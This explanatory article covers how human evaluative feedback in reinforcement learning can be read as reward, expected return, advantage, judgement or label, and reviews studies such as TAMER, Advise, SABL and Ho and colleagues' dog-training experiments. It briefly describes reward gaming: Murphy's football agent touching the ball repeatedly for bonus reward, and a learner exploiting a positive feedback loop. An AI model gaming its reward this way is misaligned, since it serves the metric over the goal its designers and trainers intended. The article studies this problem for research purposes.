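# Human evaluative feedback as an estimate of expected return or an immediate judgement of desirability

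## What do reward, return and human feedback mean?

Evaluative feedback is a person's signal of how good or bad an agent's behaviour is. It can be a key press, a spoken "yes" or "no", a score, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The agent is a program or robot that chooses actions, and the trainer is the person who watches it and sends the signals. This feedback is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, using numerical signals of how well it is doing.

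Researchers disagree about what a human trainer's numerical feedback measures. It could be a reward for the last action, which the agent should add to later rewards, or an estimate of the return, which already includes what the trainer expects to happen later. Reinforcement learning defines both terms exactly. If the agent's designer picks the wrong interpretation, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour even from sincere feedback.

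### The task as a decision process

The standard model of a task that unfolds over many steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists its five parts as (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can face.
- A is the set of actions open to it.
- P gives the transitions, meaning the probability of each next state after a particular action in a particular state.
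- r(s, a) is the reward, the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

A small example helps keep the later definitions apart. A corridor has three cells, which lie 3, 2 and 1 steps from a goal. In each cell the agent can step toward the goal or away from it. A wall closes the far end, so an agent that steps away at distance 3 stays where it is. Every step has a reward of −1, including the one that reaches the goal and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) uses almost the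 same scheme, with γ = 1 and a reward of −1 for every step that does not end the episode. Its task is a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one.

### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment t on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 1, delay leaves rewards unchanged, so an agent that starts at distance 3 and walks straight to the goal has a return of −3.

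Chance can enter through the transitions or through the policy, so the useful quantity is usually the expected return. The value of a state is

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, actions from π]

which is the return to expect from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action value fixes the first action as well:

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, later actions from π]

This is the return to expect when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The advantage is the gap between the two:

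Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The advantage of an action in a state measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average in that state. The average advantage of all the actions in a state, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, is always zero.

Some policy does at least as well as every other from every state, and an asterisk marks the quantities that belong to it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the equations that tie them together, which carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

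Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V∗(s′)], with V∗(s) = the largest Q∗(s, a) over the actions a

Here s′ is the next state, so the best achievable return after an action is the reward for that action plus the (discounted) value of s′. In the corridor, one can solve this backwards from the goal. At distance 1, the best action gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, so V∗ is −1. It is −2 at distance 2 and −3 at distance 3. Stepping away from the goal at distance 2 gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent at distance 3, where V∗ is −3, so the best achievable return after that step is −4.

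| Distance from goal | Step | Reward | Optimal Q | Optimal advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | toward | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | away (into the wall) | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | toward | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | away | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| 1 | toward | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | away | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Reward is the same in every row, so a single reward doesn't show whether the step was good. The action value differs between the two steps within a cell, but it also depends on how far the agent still has to go, so a correct step from distance 3 and a wrong step from distance 1 both have a Q of −3. Advantage removes the effect of position. It is 0 for the right step in every cell and negative for the wrong one. Under the optimal policy, advantage is never positive, because no action has a higher value than the optimal one.

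Advantages under a worse policy can be positive. Suppose the agent flips a coin in every cell. Its expected return is then −6 from distance 1, −10 from distance 2 and −12 from distance 3. A step toward the goal from distance 2 now has a Q of −7 (−1 for the step and −6 for the expected return from distance 1) and an advantage of +3, compared with 0 under the optimal policy. The advantage changes even though the corridor and the rewards stay the same, because Q and advantage are both defined relative to the agent's policy.

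The discount factor γ matters as much as the reward. With γ = 0 the return is just the next reward, so the reward column of the table would also be the Q column, and the agent would have no grounds for preferring either direction. This kind of learning is myopic, because the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards. Murphy works through a similar world of three cells in which the only reward is +1 for entering the goal. From the middle cell, both directions have a Q of 0 at γ = 0, since neither gives an immediate reward. At γ = 1 both have a Q of 1, because an agent that goes the wrong way can turn round and collect the +1 later. At γ = 0.9 the shorter route has the higher Q, 0.9 against about 0.73. In the corridor, the shorter route is better even without discounting, because each wasted step lowers the return. The designer therefore has to choose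 γ along with the rewards, since together they determine which behaviour is best.

### A person watching

When a person trains an agent by giving feedback, nobody has to write down a reward function. Two research groups built early systems of this kind in 2002 by borrowing clicker training from dog trainers, one with a robot dog and the other with a simulated one. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) stated the problem generally and called it "shaping", a term that also comes from animal training. An agent receives a sequence of states and chances to act. A person who knows what good performance looks like watches and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers that correlate with their assessment of what the agent has just done. The problem is how the agent should use those numbers to find the best policy it can.

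In experiments with an algorithm named TAMER, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on the Mountain Car problem. Each trainer watched the simulation on a screen and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. The trainers heard instructions about the task but not about how the agent worked. The agent learned only from the key presses, without access to the game's score. TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction.

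Knox and Stone built this design on a contrast between the two kinds of signal. An agent that learns from task reward faces the credit assignment problem, because any of its past actions might be responsible for a reward it receives. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) gives the example of chess, where the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. This reward is sparse and delayed, so a brilliant move and a terrible one on turn ten both earn 0.

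Knox and colleagues call even tasks with −1 on every step "sparse", because their rewards rarely distinguish good actions from bad ones. In the corridor, an agent at distance 2 gets −1 whether it steps toward the goal or away from it. If it steps away, the mistake shows up only in the total, which is at best −4 instead of −2, and the agent then has to work out which of its four steps was the bad one.

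A trainer at the same corridor can press "bad" as soon as the agent turns the wrong way, because the trainer looks ahead. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) give the example of a checkers trainer who may punish a move that loses no pieces, knowing where it leads. They conjectured that human feedback already takes the long term into account, which only observation of trainers can settle. If they are right, the agent has much less to work out, because the trainer has already considered where its actions lead.

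Human feedback still arrives slightly late. A person needs time to judge an action and press a key, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. The delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second and trainers could respond to single placements. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so the algorithm spread each key press over the two or three actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. This is still a much easier problem than working out which move in a chess game earned a reward. Trainers can also go for long stretches without giving feedback. The algorithm treats silence as no information, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

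Task reward, however, has the advantage that it cannot be wrong about the task. In the 2010 paper, Knox and Stone call it "flawless by definition", because reward and transitions together determine which behaviour counts as optimal. In the corridor, the shortest path is optimal only because each step gives a reward of −1. A trainer's feedback can be wrong because it is about a goal in the trainer's head, and the trainer can misjudge a move, get bored or settle for too little. If a trainer in the corridor presses "bad" for a correct step, the agent receives the same number as it would for a wrong one.

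The reward is "flawless" only as a definition of the formal task, and a designer can define the wrong task. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. That reward is also correct by definition, in the sense that the agent has found behaviour that earns more reward. So a written reward function, like human feedback, can fail to capture what a person wants. But the agent's formal problem contains no other fact that could make a written reward incorrect, whereas a key press is evidence about something else and can mislead.

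The Tetris results are consistent with human feedback being a rich but imperfect signal, which should produce quick progress and an early ceiling. Agents with human trainers cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. A genetic algorithm that learned without a trainer showed no improvement for its first 500 games but eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, after about 3,000 games. The comparison is loose because the two systems differed in both their learning methods and their signals, and because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game.

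Knox and colleagues conclude that the two signals are "fundamentally different" and that an agent should not simply substitute the trainer's number for r(s, a). Two of their reasons are technical. Because of the delay, a key press depends on several past states and actions, which breaks the Markov restriction. And if trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, as the paper conjectures, the feedback is not a fixed function of state and action. These reasons don't show that the substitution must fail in practice, and several research groups had already made it, but they do mean that the guarantees that come with MDPs don't automatically carry over.

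### What the agent maximises and what the trainer wants

When a person supplies the feedback, "doing well" can mean two things. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish the learning objective, which is the quantity the agent maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants. Their example is a woman who teaches a robot to come to her by rewarding every action that brings it closer and withholding reward from the rest. Her task objective is that the robot reaches her, but the robot observes only her rewards. One possible learning objective is the expected sum of all her future rewards, and another is her next reward alone.

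One can measure an agent's performance by how well it maximises its learning objective or by how well its behaviour serves the task objective. Knox and Stone report many cases in which an agent did what its learning objective required but performed the trainer's task badly. They call a policy MDP-optimal if it maximises return in the agent's formal problem, and task-optimal if it is best by the trainer's standard. People rarely make this distinction in ordinary reinforcement learning, because they score the agent on the same rewards it learned from.

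Experimenters need to measure the second level but cannot observe the trainer's thoughts, so they usually give the trainer a goal. In the Tetris and Mountain Car studies, the experimenters told trainers to teach the agent to earn the highest possible score, which they could record even though the agent did not use it. This makes the results comparable but the setting somewhat less realistic, because somebody who teaches a household robot has no such score and can judge the robot only by their own satisfaction.

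The trainer has the task objective in mind, but the designer chooses the learning objective, based on an assumption about what the feedback means. Suppose a trainer in the corridor presses the "good" key when the agent steps toward the goal from distance 2, and the computer records +1. For that step, the table lists a reward of −1 and, under the optimal policy, an action value of −2 and an advantage of 0. None of these is +1, but the designer still has to decide which of them, if any, the trainer was trying to express.

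## What could a trainer's "good" or "bad" be measuring?

When a trainer presses "good", the computer records a +1 with no unit. Designers of learning agents have interpreted this number in at least five ways, each leading to a different learning rule.

### Five readings of one key press

Some of the earliest systems treated the trainer's feedback as a reward. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent in a text-based online world called LambdaMOO, which Knox and Stone describe as learning from its users' feedback by standard reinforcement learning. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues also used human feedback as reward, to train a robot by voice. Under this approach, each signal is only part of an action's value, and the agent judges the action by adding up the signals that follow it. Knox and Stone give the discount factors as 0.7 for Cobot and 0.9 for the robot. At 0.7, a signal that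 comes two steps later counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

In a third example, Pilarski and colleagues set the reward to +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence (described in Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). The agent learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it was not.

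If the task already has a reward function, a designer can also add the feedback to it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from replacing the reward and from guidance that works alongside it. Adding a signal of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed function of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, point out that human feedback may not meet this condition, since it can be infrequent or wrong.

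The number could instead estimate the expected return. The +1 would then already include the rewards expected from later steps, so an agent that added up several such estimates would count the same future rewards more than once.

Knox and Stone treat feedback as a complete judgement of the action. If the trainer has already looked ahead, the agent can treat the response as "a direct label on recent state-action pairs". Learning then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, in which TAMER estimates H(s, a), the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. They accept that a reinforcement learning algorithm might be able to use H as its reward function, but they consider the extra computation unnecessary because H already defines a policy.

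The judgement can be crude and still be enough. If Ĥ is the agent's estimate, the only requirement is that

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

so the estimate has to put the actions within each state in the right order. A trainer who gives +1 for the right step and 0 for the wrong one teaches the same policy as a trainer who gives +5 and −20. On the other hand, a set of judgements contains a policy without containing the goal behind it, and Knox and Stone admit that this forces the trainer to micromanage. The argument also establishes only that people *can* take long-term effects into account. A trainer might foresee them perfectly well and still praise an agent for recovering from its own mistake.

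Griffith and colleagues treat feedback as a label that gives evidence about which action is right. This is close to Knox and Stone's view, except that an action is either right or wrong, with no degrees in between. Further labels only make the agent more certain which it is.

The last reading is that feedback measures advantage, or how much better the action was than what the agent usually does. The COACH algorithm uses feedback this way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea to comparisons between two stretches of behaviour.

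Researchers classify the same algorithms differently. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), classes Knox and Stone's TAMER as learning a reward function. The 2021 survey, which shares several authors with it, describes TAMER's feedback as roughly corresponding to the action value of the policy the trainer has in mind. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) likewise equates TAMER with learning Q∗ directly from feedback. Both descriptions fit because TAMER sets γ to 0, which makes reward and action value the same. The 2021 survey also moves Griffith and colleagues' algorithm from "policy labels" to "reward", which is harder to defend because that algorithm never adds up the labels.

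### What a noisy sample of return requires

People often describe human feedback loosely as a noisy estimate of how well things will go. As a statistical claim, this is quite demanding:

H = Qπ(s, a) + e

Here e is an error that averages zero for every state and action and is independent from one occasion to the next. We also need to specify the policy π, because the action value depends on it. For the step toward the goal from distance 2 in the corridor, the action value is −2 under the optimal policy, −7 for the coin-flipping agent, and about −2.9 if the trainer anticipates an agent that will soon choose the right step three times out of four. All three are valid expected returns, and a trainer could have any of them in mind.

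Scale is also a problem. Every action value in the corridor is negative, so a trainer who forecast return literally would never give praise, and a key worth +1 or −1 cannot express a value of −7. A designer can fix this by assuming that the trainer reports aQ + c, where a is positive and c is the same in every state. If c varies between states, the signal is no longer a return. For example, if c equals −aV(s), the signal is a multiple of the advantage.

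A measured return helps illustrate the requirement on errors. Suppose the coin-flipping agent starts at distance 1 many times, and we record the total reward of each run. Half of the runs end after one step with −1, and the others take three steps or more. The mean over all runs is −6. Individual runs differ from −6 by chance, and these differences average out because the expected return is by definition the long-run average. If σ² is the variance of a single run's total reward, the average of n independent runs has an expected squared error of σ²/n.

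A person's forecast can also contain a mistake that stays put. The model then needs another term:

H = Qπ(s, a) + b(s, a) + e

where b is the trainer's standing misjudgement of that action in that state. After n signals, the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, and only the second part shrinks. Suppose a trainer wrongly believes that there is another exit behind the corridor's closed end, and so rates every step away from the goal 3 points too high. At distance 2, the wrong step has a true optimal value of −4 and gets an average rating of −1, which beats the right step's −2. With a σ of 2, a hundred signals cut the expected squared error from 13 to 9.04. The agent becomes steadily more certain of the wrong answer.

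A consistent error in the trainer's ratings matters this much only if it favours one action over another. If a trainer rates every step 3 points too low, the order of the actions doesn't change, and an agent that only compares actions within a state will still choose correctly.

### Where the readings agree and where they part

Within a single state, most of the readings recommend the same action. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) doesn't change which is largest, so return and advantage favour the same action if they refer to the same policy. A competent label or a complete judgement favours the same action as Q∗. For an agent with γ = 0, even reading feedback as reward leads to the same choice, because the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback whatever the designer calls it. This makes myopic learning considerably more attractive in practice, since the designer can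 postpone much of the question of what the feedback measures.

Two trainers with the same goal can still give opposite feedback on the same action if they expect the learner to follow different policies afterwards. Suppose a walker can take a short path along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff path has the higher value for a sure-footed walker but the lower value for one who stumbles, so trainers who expect different walking later could disagree about the first step.

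Reward differs from the other candidates in that it is meant to be added up over time. Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −1 for each step away. From distance 2, an agent that walks straight there collects 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that first steps away also collects −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. With γ = 1, an agent that maximizes the sum has no reason to avoid the detour, even though all the trainer's judgements were correct.

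Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that, for the totals to be right, an action that creates a problem must lose the agent more reward than it later earns by limiting the damage. The trainer must therefore keep track of the whole sequence, which is difficult with only two buttons. They add that if only the final state matters, the total feedback must be the same along every path to it, whereas if the actions themselves matter, as in dancing, judging each action is almost by definition the right approach.

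The expected-return reading has trouble explaining feedback across different states. The right step from distance 3 and the wrong step from distance 1 both have an optimal Q of −3, so a trainer who reported expected return would have to give them the same feedback. Yet almost anyone would praise the first and scold the second. The two action values are equal under any policy that depends only on the state, and for any discount factor, because both steps have a reward of −1 and leave the agent at distance 2. (Both values are −11 for the coin-flipper.) The reading can explain the different feedback only if the wrong step changes what the trainer expects of the agent, so that a mistake next to the goal lowers the forecast for all the later steps as well.

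Advantage easily separates the two steps, both under the optimal policy and for the coin-flipping agent, where the values are +1 and −5. But optimal advantage is never above 0, so it cannot explain why a trainer would press "good" unless the trainer's neutral point is something other than 0.

These differences give experimenters something to look for:

| Reading | Meaning of zero | Meaning of a larger number | Same scale in every state? | Changes as the learner improves? |
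| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward to be summed | Adds nothing to the total | Adds more to the total | Yes | No |
| Expected return | Later rewards cancel out | More reward to come | Yes | Only if the trainer has the current or an anticipated policy in mind |
| Complete judgement | Neither good nor bad | More desirable than the alternatives | Not needed | Not necessarily, though the trainer's standards may rise |
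| Label of the right action | No label | No meaning, or more certainty | No scale | No |
| Advantage | As good as the reference policy's average | A bigger improvement on that average | Yes | Yes, if the reference is the current policy |

One could show trainers two mistakes that waste different numbers of steps. If the agent steps away from the goal at distance 3, it hits the wall and wastes one step. If it does so at distance 2, it wastes two. A trainer who reports optimal advantage should object twice as strongly to the second mistake, while one who gives labels should say "wrong" to both. One could also show the same correct step taken by a clumsy agent and by a skilled one. The step's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour is larger for the clumsy agent, but the label is "right" both times.

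Magnitude is the hardest of these to interpret. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) note that if feedback is read as a number, "Great!" can count for more than "good", so one approved action can rank above another. If feedback is read as a label, the stronger word could mean that the trainer is surer, since people are less likely to shout praise by mistake. It could also express frustration, or the trainer's opinion of the agent's overall performance. In their studies, trainers had one strength of praise and one of criticism, and the algorithms counted only the last signal after each action, so trainers could correct a mistake.

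### Labels as evidence

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, uses the label reading. The agent learns from task reward, and after some actions it also receives the label "right" or "wrong". The researchers assume that the trainer knows the right answer but that noise in the channel flips some labels, so each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose an action has collected r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, this record has probability C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is wrong, the exponents change places. With even odds to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

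P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w

Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals matters, so thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals have the same effect as three approvals alone. Each net approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). At C = 0.8 that factor is 4, so three net approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. At C = 0.55 three net approvals give a probability of only about 0.65, and at C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the labels carry no information.

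Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has one right action, so a "wrong" for one action counts in favour of the others. The weight of action a is then C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' Δ). If the step toward the goal has a Δ of 3 and the step away has a Δ of −1, the odds rise from 64:1 to 256:1.

The agent's learning method also estimates the probability that each action is the best one. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the designer never has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. If the correct step has a 0.3 chance of being best based on experience so far and a 0.985 chance based on the labels, the combined probability is about 0.965.

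Methods that turn labels into rewards must set how much reward a label is worth, which can be hard. The experiments used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, and one of the rival methods added a bonus to actions the trainer had approved. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 helped when half of the actions received a label and 80% of the labels were correct. When every action received a label but only 55% of the labels were correct, the same bonus made the agent learn far worse than an agent without feedback.

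With perfect labels after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where 0 is the score of the same learner without feedback. Adding the labels to the task reward as a bonus scored 0.54 and 0.11. But when only half of the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise scored 0.13 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.25 for the bonus method. Advise is also fairly robust to a wrong estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the agent nearly ignore the labels, while assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games. Griffith and colleagues warn, however, that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy.

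The trainer in all these runs was a program that knew the best action in each state and made errors at random. The results therefore show that Advise works well if the label reading is true, but they are not evidence that people give feedback of this kind.

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. They set C, the assumed probability that a teacher's feedback is correct, to 0.7, and compared the volunteers with a simulated teacher that judged the same actions. Over 1,000 games of learning on one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with a human teacher. On a second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

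Human feedback did better because the simulated teacher had only one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, while people could approve several good ways to play. So the volunteers probably used "correct" to mean something closer to "this is fine" than to "this is the single best action". Because they judged recordings, the experiment couldn't show whether people change their labels as a learner improves, which is where the label and advantage readings differ most.

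### When the same error repeats

The figure of 0.985 depends on the labels being independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

In the extreme case, a trainer who is right about 80% of actions would always repeat the same verdict on the same action. Further approvals would then add no information, and the probability that the action is right would stay at 0.8. For actions with three approvals, Advise would calculate an error rate of about one in 65, while the true rate would be one in five. Ten approvals would bring the calculated rate below one in a million without changing the true one.

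A milder mixture does nearly as much harm. Suppose the trainer's belief is correct for 90% of actions and each key press matches that belief 87.5% of the time. Individual presses are then correct exactly 80% of the time, so a designer who checked them against the truth would reasonably set C to 0.8. After three approvals, the probability that the action is right is about 0.90, not the 0.985 implied by C = 0.8. More approvals can never raise it above 0.9, because repetition compensates for mistaken key presses but not for false beliefs.

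The standing term b in the forecast model poses the same difficulty. Treating feedback as a label removes the need to estimate a return, but it doesn't make the trainer's mistakes independent. A designer could limit their effect by capping the weight of repeated labels from one person, or by collecting labels from trainers who are unlikely to share the same misconception.

### What silence can mean

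Advise learns nothing from an action that receives no label, so it misses any information in silence. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Loftin and colleagues start from dog training, where trainers often give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing about mistakes, so a missing treat can indicate a mistake.

Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) describes the trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges whether the action was correct with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

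- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was incorrect

If a trainer mostly gives praise, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. An agent that starts with four actions equally likely to be correct, tries one and gets no feedback should lower that action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.07. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped, and silence becomes evidence that the action was correct. If the two values are equal, silence provides no evidence either way.

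The agent therefore has to know the trainer's habits, and a wrong assumption makes it take criticism for approval. A second version, I-SABL, infers the habits during training. If explicit feedback has already settled which action is correct in some situations, the agent can look at how often the trainer stayed silent there. For each situation it then picks the action with the highest value of

α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × (silences)

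where α and β are weights that it recalculates as it learns, and β is negative if silence tends to follow mistakes.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested SABL and I-SABL online. People taught an animated dog to chase away rats that came from twelve points around a field. In the first study, 53% of SABL sessions reached a fully correct policy, against 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. SABL's advantage cannot have come from interpreting silence, because the experimenters had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value. The second study better isolates the effect of interpreting silence, with 50% of I-SABL sessions reaching a fully correct policy, compared with 23% for SABL.

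The dog's move did not affect where the next rat appeared, so its actions had no long-term consequences. In such a task, immediate reward and return rank the actions identically. The studies are good evidence for treating feedback as discrete signals from trainers with different habits, but they don't show whether trainers were also predicting future reward.

Experimenters can also misread silence. In Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study, agents did better when they counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told beforehand that it would count as criticism. This may reflect the quality of play in the recorded games rather than what the volunteers meant by silence. The play was better than random, and artificial feedback that approved every action also did better than feedback that condemned every action.

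## How do people reward and punish a learner?

A simulated trainer gives feedback according to whichever interpretation its programmer chose, so only studies of real people can show which interpretation matches how people give feedback. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal ran one of the first such studies, in which people trained a simulated kitchen robot named Sophie to bake a cake.

### Rewards for actions that have not happened yet

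In MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, eighteen people in the lab trained a learner called Sophie, who could turn left or right and pick up, put down or use objects. They moved a slider to send her a number between −1 and 1. The researchers told them that they could not communicate with her directly but could give periodic feedback on how she was doing. All but one taught her the task, though the time it took depended heavily on their strategy.

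Trainers also sent many rewards to encourage an action that Sophie seemed likely to take next, rather than to judge one she had already taken. An ordinary reinforcement learner credits a reward to its past actions, so it misattributes these rewards. Suppose Sophie puts the eggs back on the shelf by mistake and then turns toward the flour. If the trainer sends +1 to encourage her to pick up the flour, the learner credits the reward to putting the eggs back.

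This is different from the foresight that Knox and Stone attribute to trainers. A checkers trainer who punishes a move because of where it leads is still judging that move. Sophie's trainers used the slider to give guidance. None of the five readings covers this, because in all of them the signal is about an action already taken.

People can also punish a learner before it acts. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a child and a dog who receive strong negative feedback before they have done anything harmful, because an observer has inferred what they intend. The researchers therefore redesigned TAMER to learn from feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, so that a robot can learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one. They used this version to teach navigation to a humanoid robot called Nexi.

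Thomaz and Breazeal also changed their agent, Sophie, so that her gaze showed which action she was considering and trainers knew better what they were encouraging. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their later work, also describes a separate target for rewards and an undo function. MIT Media Lab reports that an agent designed around people's habits learned faster and more effectively. It also found that trainers changed how they gave rewards as they refined their idea of how Sophie worked, and gave more positive than negative feedback overall.

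### Incentives or comments

The Sophie study showed that people break the rules of the reward channel, but it was not designed to test whether they expect a learner to add up rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues designed an experiment to test this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the same data and added five more experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

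Both papers compare two hypotheses about what teachers expect. Suppose parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. They might expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, which makes the candy an incentive. Or they might expect him to conclude that using the toilet must be correct because they gave him candy for it, which makes the candy a comment on what he did.

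Each hypothesis corresponds to a learner. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as reward and acts to collect the highest discounted total of it.

The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π∗, the behaviour that the teacher wants. After a history h of states s, actions a and feedback f, it calculates

P(π∗ | h) ∝ P(π∗) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π∗) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π∗) × …

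In the simplest version, the learner assumes that the teacher rewards actions that match the target policy and punishes the rest. This applies the label reading to whole policies instead of single actions.

The two learners end up behaving the same way if the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, or if γ is 0. To tell them apart, an experiment needs a task with several steps and a way back to the start, so that a learner that counts future rewards can collect the same ones repeatedly.

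### A dog, a path and a garden

The researchers used a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the house in the top right corner by the path, without entering the garden.

| Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path | Path | House |
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start (path) | Garden | Garden |

The correct route is up, up, right, right. A teacher praises every correct step (+0.5), including leaving the garden, and scolds every wrong one (−0.5). A dog that treats this feedback as comment on each step learns the route. But a dog could also go up, up, right, then down, down through the garden and left to the start. This loop is a positive circuit because it earns four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of +1, and the dog can repeat it forever. With γ = 0.9, endless looping is worth about 2.04 from the start, while walking straight home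 is worth about 1.72.

A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid such loops, either by rewarding it only for reaching the house or by punishing it more heavily for going back. The teacher has no reason to avoid them if the feedback is a comment on actions.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. The feedback scale ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). People's feedback for the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average.

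The researchers also asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would like. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. So most of them believed the dog would find the loop worthwhile overall, at least when they considered the sequence on its own. Using these answers, Ho and colleagues counted 36 people whose feedback contained at least one positive circuit. They didn't have to assume a value for γ, or assume that a shock exactly cancels a treat, to get this count.

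The feedback fell mostly into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that took the dog away from the house, which creates an even simpler loop of walking back and forth. Misunderstanding the goal explains little of this, since eleven of the sixteen had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand. In the 2015 analysis, Ho and colleagues found only one person whose feedback pattern suited a reward-maximising learner.

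Praise and scolding are comments by nature, so a follow-up with 80 people tested whether the scale itself had pushed people toward communication. Half could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only verbal feedback. Positive circuits appeared for 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

### Training one dog over time

Isolated moves may be an unfair test, because a good trainer might reward every small success early on and then withdraw the rewards, as animal trainers do. In the second set of experiments, people trained one dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted to improve over several days. The trainers believed the dog was responding to them.

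In the shorter version, with 37 people, the dog performed perfectly on days 6 and 7 and walked the six-step loop on day 8. Trainers still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. In the longer version, with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop on day 12. The average was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

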